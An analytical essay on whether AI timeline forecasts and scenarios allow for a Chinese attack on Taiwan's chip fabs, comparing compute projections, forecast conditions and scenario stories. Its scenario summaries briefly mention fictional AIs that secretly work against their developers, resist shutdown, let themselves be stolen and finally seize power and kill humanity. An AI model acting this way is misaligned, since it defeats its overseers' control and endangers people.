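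A very wide range may include the outcome of a war by accident. Epoch AI's 2024 range for training compute in 2030 has a low end of 20 million H100e, a fifth of the median. If the stock would otherwise grow at Dean's rate of 2.25-fold a year, a complete halt in growth two years before the end date would leave it at almost exactly a fifth of its projected size. A halt three years before would leave about 9 million, which is below the range. But Epoch AI derived its low end mainly from the possibility that packaging and memory would expand slowly, so the probability it gives to an outcome near 20 million doesn't include the probability of a war.

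### Should a compute projection include a war?

A commenter in a forum discussion about preparing for a Taiwan crisis suspected that most compute-based timeline models, including Epoch AI's, leave out such a crisis, but wasn't sure they should include it. The supply projections described here do leave it out, except that *AI in 2030* mentions war in passing.

The doubt is also reasonable, because people who study packaging capacity have no special insight into Beijing's intentions. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that experts on geopolitics have a poor forecasting record themselves. Mixing a guess about war into a well-measured growth rate would make the rate harder to check, and readers with their own view of the risk would have to remove the forecaster's guess before using the rate.

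These are good reasons to keep the war out of the growth rate, but a forecaster could still state that the projection assumes no war and add one alternative case in which most production in Taiwan stops. With Dean's numbers, calculating that case takes one line of arithmetic and no estimate of how likely the war is. None of the projections in the table includes the statement or the alternative case.

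| Projection | Growth per year | Dependence on TSMC | Treatment of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | Stock of compute: 2.25-fold to the end of 2027 | Explicit: wafers, packaging and new processes | Absent |
| Juijn and colleagues, June 2026 | Stock in gigawatts: 2.2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2031 | Unstated: enters through the EUV machines and the earlier forecast | Absent |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Production of AI processors: 1.3- to 2-fold to 2030 | Explicit: wafers and packaging | Absent from the analysis of chip supply |
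| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Installed capacity: 2.3-fold to 2030 | Unstated: enters through the trend in chip supply | Named once as a threat to investment, without a number |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Stock of compute: about 3-fold in 2026 | Unstated: enters through chip sales | Absent |

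## Timeline models and the assumption of no disruption

A timeline model can safely use a peacetime chip projection as long as its makers say that its dates assume peace. The AI Futures Project is a good case for checking whether forecasters do this, because it has published many models and updates over time and has changed how it describes their assumptions.

### Two statements in the April 2025 forecast

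*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates.

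The forecast opens by assuming no large-scale catastrophe (the examples are a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and "no significant supply chain disruptions". The examples do not include a conventional war over Taiwan, but an invasion or blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would disrupt the supply chain.

Lifland and Jurkovic then give an "all-things-considered" forecast, which combines their two models with outside influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

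| Forecaster | Median dates from the models | All-things-considered median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The two statements are compatible if the assumption of no disruption applies only to the models and not to the last column. The term "all-things-considered" suggests this reading, but Lifland and Jurkovic do not say where the assumption stops applying. The adjustment might instead cover only milder geopolitical effects, such as export controls, and still assume that chips keep arriving from Taiwan. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Lifland's "2030" accounts for the risk of losing that supply.

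They also don't say how large the geopolitical adjustment is. The table gives only a rough upper limit. The all-things-considered median is later than the models' by one year for Jurkovic and FutureSearch and by two or three years for Lifland, and those gaps include every influence outside the models. In May 2025 Lifland revised the models, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030, at most a year from the all-things-considered date from April.

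Lifland later explained the gap without mentioning geopolitics. In the post introducing the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland recalled pushing the earlier date back because of "unknown unknowns", meaning undiscovered mistakes and omissions in the model. A war could count as one of these, but it is a known possibility with published probabilities, so a forecaster could have dealt with it separately.

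The intervals also do not show whether Lifland's all-things-considered forecast accounts for a war. A war would mostly extend the late end of the forecast. Lifland's all-things-considered interval runs past 2050, but so does the interval from one of Lifland's models, which assumes no disruption.

### How compute enters the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced these methods in December 2025. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. To decide how capable such an AI has to be, the project extended a trend measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people.

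The model expresses the required capability as an amount of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles the compute in its largest training run and finds algorithms that are twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold. The model projects both quantities and calculates when their product reaches the required level.

A halt in chip deliveries would slow both hardware and software progress, because compute determines the size of the training run and the number of experiments. Neither would stop immediately, since companies would keep the chips they had, and in most of the model's simulations most of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

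Changes to the AI Futures Project's forecast give some idea of how much compute matters. With median settings, its old model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027, and its new model predicts December 2031. The project attributes about one year of this difference to slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce, and about another year to counting compute for experiments, which the old model left out. These are modest corrections to a peacetime projection, and a sudden loss of most new chips would change the compute input much more.

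The post lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as reasons why compute growth could slow, but it does not mention a war. All of these limits would normally take effect gradually.

Compute may matter even more after the automated coder arrives. The project also models "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, to estimate whether AI could keep speeding up AI research through better taste alone, with no additional chips. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before, so the process would slow down. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. Where the process slows, progress towards superintelligence depends more on growth in compute, and some simulated intelligence explosions fizzle out until more compute becomes available. A war that began after coding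 had been automated could therefore still cause a long delay.

Two of the forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median but spread the probability more widely, with a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His reasons include doubts about METR's trend, possible limits to current training methods and some private information. Neither forecaster mentions Taiwan in the post, although a date as late as 2085 could accommodate the delay a war might cause.

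### The August 2026 condition

The forecasts soon moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and tried to settle what the dates meant.

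They wrote that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or assuming that nothing held progress back. Their supplementary materials had implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible".

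This admission also affects how to read the December dates. Lifland's mid-2032 date looked like an all-things-considered forecast, but it is now unclear whether it allowed for any political obstacles, so no one can tell what allowance, if any, it made for a war.

The authors still adjust the model's output by judgement, and they list their main reasons:

- Lifland again allows for unknown mistakes and data shortages, which make the automated coder later. For the period after it arrives, Lifland expects faster progress than the model does, because AI might also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.
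- Brendan Halstead cites new evidence of good research taste in AI systems, the possibility that poor judgement or alignment holds them back, and inputs that may understate recent progress and spending. Halstead also allows for unknown unknowns, and cuts the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.
- Kokotajlo moves the date one month earlier, because events have so far run at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and knows of no other consideration strong enough to justify a significant change.

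War is not among these reasons. That would be entirely proper if the new condition excluded it, but the wording leaves this open.

The authors give government intervention to slow AI down as an example of something they exclude. A reader could reasonably class a war as another non-technical slowdown, since it has political causes too. But a war would delay AI by destroying fabs or cutting them off, and the supply of chips helps determine how fast progress can technically go. If developers in a world at war did everything possible with the chips they had left, they would still be going as fast as was technically feasible, so the forecast's condition would hold even though the forecast was far too early.

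The April 2025 condition had avoided this problem by naming supply chains. The August wording settles how the forecasts treat regulation but makes their treatment of Taiwan less clear. A reader who wants to correct the dates for the risk of war needs to add that risk if the condition excludes a war, but would count it twice if the condition permits one and the forecasters already allowed for it.

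One of the new forecasting methods cannot account for a war over Taiwan. It extends the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the gain (the factor minus one) doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. The calculation does not include chip supply, so the date would be the same even if shipments from Taiwan stopped in 2027.

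The full model does respond to changes in compute. In August its developers added a simulation of the leading company's training run, partly to study policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A war would also reduce that compute, so the model already has much of what a wartime version would need.

### The November 2026 forecast

In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. With AI this capable, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts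 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

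They checked the result with several methods. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when the simulations must also match an estimate for May. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up that researchers report gives mid-2028.

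The headline forecast is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is narrower than the August wording, and on a plain reading it does not exclude a war over Taiwan, because an invasion would slow AI as a side effect. Only a blockade intended to hold back American AI might count as deliberate, and the authors presumably had pauses and regulation in mind. The forecast should therefore include the risk of war, and the authors should have allowed for it when they wrote "likely".

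For dates this close, it hardly matters whether the forecasters accounted for the risk of war. The crowd forecast that McGuire and Ottinger cite implies a risk of invasion of about 4.5% a year, or about 5% between the update and the end of 2027. If any invasion in that period prevented the more advanced milestone from being reached before 2028, the forecasters' estimates of 35–65% would fall to about 33–62%. That drop of two to three percentage points is about a tenth of the spread among their estimates. The real effect would be smaller, because an invasion late in 2027 would leave little time for a chip shortage to affect the outcome.

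One of the methods, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself through better software so quickly that it needs no additional chips. In that case, a war that stopped the fabs but spared the data centres might come too late to slow progress much.

### The argument over leaving the war out

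*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks forecasters to say when they have left out a war and to estimate its probability. It cites the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts as an example of not doing so, because they did not mention a conflict. This criticism is slightly too broad, since the April 2025 forecast did flag supply disruptions, though without naming Taiwan. But the essay is right about the missing probability, because none of the project's forecasts described here estimates how likely a war is.

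In August, Lifland and colleagues briefly defended conditional forecasts. They think forecasting the fastest feasible path is more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown are. This is a good argument for leaving out slowdowns caused by regulation, because governments and AI companies read these forecasts to decide whether to slow down. If the dates already included the chance that they would, they would partly be reading a prediction of their own decision, and a forecaster who expected strong regulation might publish a date so late that regulation seemed unnecessary.

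The argument is weaker for a war over Taiwan. A regulator in Brussels or a safety researcher in London can't control whether Beijing attacks and has to plan for the possibility. American and Chinese officials have more influence, but even they would want to know how much AI progress depends on peace. The forecasters, like the makers of chip projections, could say they lack expertise on China, but they could still cite someone else's probability of war alongside their results.

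*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* and the project do not disagree much. The essay also asks for forecasts of AI progress in the event of a war, which would be conditional too. A date that assumes peace, a date that assumes war and a probability to weight them would satisfy both sides and be more informative than any of the three alone.

They disagreed more sharply over how soon AI would arrive. The essay originally said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. In the comments, Kokotajlo called this a misleading account of the new model. The author apologised, changed the text to refer to only some of the forecasters, and acknowledged that a median in the early 2030s still puts half the probability earlier. Another commenter doubted that the correction affected the argument. Forecasts at the time gave at most a 27% chance of an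 automated coder by January 2028, so most of the probability still lay more than a year after a possible invasion in January 2027.

The forecast dates have since changed considerably. The table shows the probability of an invasion before each date, assuming a constant annual risk of 4.5%. These probabilities are not the forecasters' own and exclude the additional risk of a blockade.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Chance of an invasion first |
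|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 21% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | 26% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 16% |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 10% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | 5% |

The fall since December is steeper than the table shows, because the milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the automated coder. The essay allows for such a change in a footnote, advising readers who are fairly confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 to give its argument less weight.

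It would make sense to include a statement about Taiwan in every forecast. The November forecasters still see a 35–65% chance that the more advanced milestone will not arrive before 2028, and in those cases the risk of war keeps accumulating. Their dates have also moved by years in both directions since April 2025, so a statement that seems unnecessary while the median is 2027 would be needed again if the next update moved it to 2032.

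The third is that faster AI progress might itself make a war more likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that an intelligence explosion would probably raise the risk. The team behind AI 2027 runs wargames in which players act out an AI race, starting from the scenario's state of the world in April 2027. Taiwan is sometimes invaded in these games, and a few escalate to a third world war. The constant 4.5% does not reflect this possibility, or any special danger in 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces, by which they reportedly hope to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan. However, even if every invasion ruled out success, the risk would have to reach about 15% by the end of 2027 to take ten percentage points off a 65% forecast.

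The November paper calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments followed that advice, the condition of no deliberate slowdown would no longer hold, and the milestones might come years later. A ten-year delay would expose AI development to the full 37% risk of invasion in the crowd forecast, unless the agreement also made relations between Washington and Beijing safer. Someone planning for a long pause therefore needs an estimate of the war risk much more than someone who expects superhuman researchers next year.

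### Other timeline models

The AI Futures Project traces compute-based forecasts back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on the compute needed to train a system like the brain, added expected progress in algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 used a similar compute requirement but assumed that AI would gradually take over research tasks, which brought the date forward to 2040.

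The project's summary of these models lists their inputs as compute, algorithms and, in Davidson's case, automation, and mentions no allowance for a war. Such an allowance would have mattered more then than now, because the predicted dates were decades away. At a constant 4.5% a year, the chance of an invasion between 2020 and 2050 would be about 75%, although the annual risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. So far, though, these models have underestimated the pace of progress. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

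A more recent model makes the dependence on compute unusually direct. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates for years. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, A. They also assume that researchers improve A by running experiments:

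dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Hardware and algorithms then both depend on compute growth, so if compute growth halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well.

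Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the link between training compute and ability, on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms stay the same and only the training compute varies. On logarithmic scales the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The result supports the link, but Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive.

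The model forecasts that an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute follows OpenAI's spending projections, which slow down from about 2028, rather than its historical growth. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This slowdown comes from a company's budget, and the model has no separate term for a war. Like the AI Futures Project's models, it can show the effects of having less compute but does not estimate how likely a loss of compute is.

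Whitfill and colleagues also published a web app that converts any projected path of compute into a path for the time horizon. A reader could enter a path in which compute growth stops in the year of an invasion. The app accepts compute either as a number of operations or as dollars, but the dollar version assumes that prices keep falling as they did from 2018 to 2025. In a war, chips would be scarce and companies might spend more money for less compute, so only the number of operations would make sense as an input.

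The simple proportional rule works well for a gradual slowdown in compute growth, but it exaggerates the immediate effect of a sudden one, because it makes all progress stop as soon as compute stops growing. Under the equation for A, researchers with a constant supply of compute still find better algorithms, but each improvement takes longer than the last. If λ is 1 and experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year, the growth rate of A falls by half after about nine months and to roughly a fifth of its original level after three years.

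The model also rules out a software-only singularity, since it assumes that experimental compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Under that assumption, a long halt in chip supply would severely slow AI progress. If automated researchers can instead make much better use of a fixed number of chips, as Davidson's newer model supposes, the same halt might delay AI only slightly. Forecasters who agree on the probability of war could therefore disagree by years about its effect on AI.

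## Taiwan in written scenarios

A timeline model can leave out war over Taiwan. But because Taiwan makes most of the AI chips, a scenario about an AI race between the United States and China has to include what the two governments do about the island, even if they do nothing. Readers can compare such scenarios by asking whether a conflict occurs, what causes it, what happens to the chip factories, and how far it moves the date of advanced AI.

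### Plans for an attack that never comes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down to make its AI safe. China doesn't attack Taiwan in either ending, though its leaders consider it several times.

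AI 2027 first raises the possibility of war over Taiwan in its account of mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has begun to merge the country's AI companies into a single project. Some Party members want to go further and cancel out the West's advantage in chips with a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. China's intelligence agencies instead plan to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which a thief can copy and run). Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why China prefers theft to force, but theft takes far fewer resources and helps with China's weakness in algorithms, which a blockade would not.

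In the scenario AI 2027, China steals an AI model called Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, but the moves have no further consequences.

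A footnote to the same month also mentions Taiwan, but as an ordinary crisis that may have nothing to do with AI. AI has risen to second place on the American administration's list of priorities, and the footnote gives examples of what might be first: an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home.

By August 2027 the Chinese leadership is more worried. China has 10% of the world's compute while American companies have 70%, and it has just lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. Doves propose another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, while hawks want to act against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, without success. Nobody in the story responds to the hawks' proposal, and in September the plot moves on to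 Agent-4, an AI that secretly works against its developers.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a safer model, losing its lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the compute of five rival companies to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. In December 2027 China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls. Two months later the president decides to race for a decisive lead, hoping that China won't fight. China does not go to war, and in July 2028 the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty.

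The race ending never mentions Taiwan. In November 2027 China is three months behind, fears that American AI could bring down its government, and offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses. China therefore has stronger reasons to attack than the hawks had in August, but no one in the scenario proposes it. Both countries spend 2028 building new weapons. In 2029 their AIs arrange a peace that serves only the AIs, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

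### What an attack would have changed

The effect of an attack would have depended heavily on its date. In the race ending, AI becomes much better than the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027. If an attack in mid-2026 had stopped all chip production, the world would have reached that December with about 30% of the compute it has in the story, assuming the 2.25-fold annual growth in Dean's compute forecast.

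By August 2027 only four months remain. If Taiwan's fabs stopped then, the dies already in process could keep shipments going for about that long, unless a blockade cut them off. Even then, OpenBrain could get more compute without new chips, because the White House already has a plan to give it its rivals' data centres, which would increase its compute 2.5-fold. So China's motive for attacking grows during the story, even as the damage an attack could do to American AI shrinks.

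China would lose chips too. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that it adds 1.5 million H100e in the year to mid-2026: 800,000 from Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports, such as the weaker chips Nvidia designs for China. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, China would lose up to 47% of its new compute if Taiwan's production stopped. The United States would lose more than 80% of its new chips, so China would gain ground, but slowly, because American companies would keep their much larger existing stock.

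The slowdown ending implicitly relies on Taiwan's chip fabs. To enforce the treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, and fabs start converting to make them in August 2028. Most of the fabs that could convert quickly would be in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion in December 2027 would probably have destroyed the means of carrying out the treaty.

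A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* pointed out another problem. OpenBrain can stop and retrain because it has a lead. If a war left the two countries with about the same amount of compute, neither company would have a lead, and neither could pause to fix a dangerous AI without falling behind. A war could therefore rule out the better ending even if it hardly changed the date of superhuman AI.

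### Later versions of the race

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links to a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. In *AI 2027*, the same provocation in February 2027 leads only to some military posturing. Both reactions are believable, which shows how much a scenario depends on its writer's judgement at a single point.

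The date is harder to believe, because the story assumes that China doesn't invade before 2034. At the crowd forecast's 4.5% a year, the chance that China invades for any reason between the start of 2027 and the start of 2034 is about 28%.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) returns to 2027, but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. DeepCent starts the year more than six months behind. In October, Agent-4 deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and by early November China leads the AI race for the first time. Up to that point, neither government considers moving against Taiwan. China has taken the lead without putting the world's chip supply at risk, so it has less reason to attack.

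The scenario keeps the dates of *AI 2027* because changing too many variables at once "would muddy the analysis". That is a sensible rule for studying how rival AIs might behave, and a good reason to leave out a war. The AI Futures Project adds that many of the same dynamics would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, but this is less safe to assume about the chip supply. If the chance of China invading Taiwan is 4.5% a year, the chance that it invades before the story begins is about 13% for a 2030 start and 31% for a 2035 start.

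### Stories in which the war comes first

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum story written in response to *AI 2027*, uses the same companies and most of the same technical assumptions but changes the politics. In 2025 a trade war leads to a depression, and many AI companies fail. By early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain reuses old ones. China, which depends on older and smuggled chips, can't keep up even with OpenBrain's slow growth.

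In this scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports little from the island. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from capturing it. The United States and China both rush to build a replacement, which will take more than four years. An American executive order limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself, while China pools everything it has.

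AI keeps improving for a while on the existing hardware. In early 2027 DeepCent has a model slightly better than its best human researcher, and the Chinese government steals most of the important American research. By the end of the year, progress is very slow. The author finds some hope in this, because Washington and Beijing now have time to agree on limits to new fabs before the chip shortage ends. They don't think this future is the most likely one and admit that the title is partly a joke.

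Several things besides the invasion slow AI progress in this story. The United States lost most of its Taiwanese chips months earlier, the depression has cut investment, and the executive order restricts OpenBrain further. The story also differs from *AI 2027* in how much AIs speed up research. Thousands of copies of DeepCent's model think so much alike that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues, and they speed up research threefold. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs speed up algorithmic progress about 50-fold by September 2027. Because AI progress in the "optimistic" story would probably slow down even without an invasion, readers can't use it to measure the effect of the war, a problem the AI Futures Project wanted to avoid.

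The author also exaggerates the loss of chips. TSMC has many fabs in Taiwan, and its engineers would have to disable all of the advanced ones to cause a loss that large. The fabs in Arizona and Korea would still be running.

The *AI 2027* side replied that the story ends too soon, since it does not say what happens in 2028 and 2029. This is a fair objection, because the author promises a future in which superhuman AI does not arrive before the end of the decade. In the story, researchers believe they could make AI about 100 times more efficient before reaching theoretical limits. That gain would equal about 3.3 years of compute growth at fourfold a year, without requiring new chips.

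Whether the promise holds depends on how quickly researchers find those gains. During 2027 the cost of compute falls by half. If it kept halving every year, researchers would gain another factor of four by the end of 2029 and need more than six years for the full factor of 100, by which time the new foundries would be open. But if AIs took over the search for better algorithms, as they do in *AI 2027*, superhuman AI could arrive before the foundries opened. The promise therefore depends on AIs being weak at this research as well as on a war.

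*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan joins the existing wars over Ukraine and Iran. Russia and China already coordinate against the United States, which has commitments in Europe and the Middle East and has moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. A long war in Iran would give Beijing an opportunity at about the time its forces are supposed to be ready to fight for Taiwan. But the author argues that a US victory in Iran could make this scenario less likely, because more control over Middle Eastern oil would give the United States more leverage over China.

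The author is most interested in the outcome where Russia, China and Iran win completely. China takes control of Taiwan, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. The result depends on what happens to the fabs, which the author doesn't discuss. If the fabs survived and their engineers cooperated, China would gain the chips it lacks. Otherwise, it would have to rely on its own less advanced chipmakers, and could lead only because the American industry had collapsed. A commenter thought the United States and China might both lose, because the end of trade between them could cause an economic crisis that held back AI in both countries, and attacks on power grids would delay it further.

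In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, China might decide to invade after recognising either American weakness in September 2025 or the importance of AGI in May 2026. The author notes that forecasters began to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine only in September 2021, and concludes that China might need just six months between decision and attack. The essay therefore dates the destruction of Taiwan to March or November 2026. The March war, whose trigger is unrelated to AI, would harm AI progress more because it comes eight months earlier. If compute grows 2.25-fold a year, the March war would leave the world with about 42% less of it than the November war.

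A blockade of Taiwan might not stop chip exports at all. In *An optimistic scenario for Taiwan* (2025), China surrounds the island in April 2028. Ships leaving Taiwan have to submit to inspection, and aircraft have to land on the mainland to be inspected before they fly on. China threatens to seize or sink ships that refuse, and to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane evade the rule, but it does nothing to the ships and planes beyond inspecting them. The scenario's author admits to knowing less about this subject than about most of their other subjects.

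Under these rules, AI companies could still receive their chips, but somewhat later. Beijing would gain the power to cut them off or to let through only the shipments it approved. The date of advanced AI might not change until China used that power, so a forecaster who assumed that every blockade stops supply completely would overestimate the effect of this one.

### Does AI cause the war?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* claims that most AI forecasts make AI the main cause of any conflict, which readers can check against these stories. The essay lists several other reasons why China might act. China is building special landing barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the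 essay appeared, may also want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

The table compares the scenarios that give enough detail to answer most of the four questions.

| Scenario | Conflict over Taiwan | Cause or motive | Fabs | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | None, though China considers one in 2026 and 2027 | American lead in chips | Not damaged | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | None, though China considers war in December 2027 | Fear of a permanent American lead, and existing plans to invade | Convert to chips that enforce a treaty | None |
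| AI Futures Project, 2026 | None by early November 2027 | None | Not mentioned | None |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Invasion in late 2026 | An old plan, brought forward during the AI race | TSMC's engineers destroy them | No superhuman AI before 2030 |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | War in about 2027 | Wars elsewhere give China an opportunity | Not stated | China leads by 2030 or earlier |
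| *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* | War in March or November 2026 | American weakness or the importance of AGI | Destroyed | Less compute for AI developers |

Counting the blockades of 2028 and 2034, five of these stories include an attack on Taiwan. AI is clearly the main cause only in the 2034 blockade. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China had always planned to invade, but it does so a year or two early in the hope of gaining the lead in compute. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, AI is one of two possible triggers. China acts mainly for other reasons in the remaining two.

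The claim about most forecasts is therefore wrong for this small group. It fits *AI 2027* better, where Chinese leaders usually discuss Taiwan because of chips. A footnote in the essay slightly overstates this by describing the American advantage in compute as the leaders' only reason. By December 2027 they are preparing to invade "anyway", which suggests an older plan, although the word could also refer to the hawks' demands in August. Several of the stories with other causes are short forum posts, and two of them respond directly to *AI 2027*. These posts may cover the war because the better-known scenario had left it out.

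The cause of a war matters for AI timelines because it affects when the war can happen. Leaders will fight over AI only once they see it as decisive. By then, as in August 2027 in the story, the leading company may already have most of the chips it needs. A war over national unity, or one that exploits an American distraction, could start years earlier, before most of those chips exist. A forecaster who considers only wars about AI will therefore tend to underestimate how much a war could delay AI.

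A war that starts for other reasons could also turn into one about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a war in which American or Chinese leaders recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting. The two countries might then attack each other's fabs and data centres and start secret government projects, with little time for safety research. Enough sabotage on both sides could delay AGI considerably. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, however, most American politicians still don't treat AI as a security priority after the invasion.

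Taiwan makes few decisions in these stories. Its engineers act in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, and its government restricts trade with the United States, but elsewhere other countries mostly decide what happens. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complained about this, pointing out that Taiwan makes long-range cruise missiles and once had a secret nuclear weapons programme, so it might be able to deter an attack. Another commenter replied that a new nuclear programme would make war highly probable. In that case, the timing of the war would depend on Taiwan's attempt to defend itself rather than on AI or Beijing's timetable.

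### What one storyline can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. This method tends to leave out wars. If the risk of invasion is 4.5% a year, it is about 0.4% in any one month, so peace is always the most likely next step. A writer who chose the most likely step every month would never include a war, even though the chance of one over 15 years would be about 50%.

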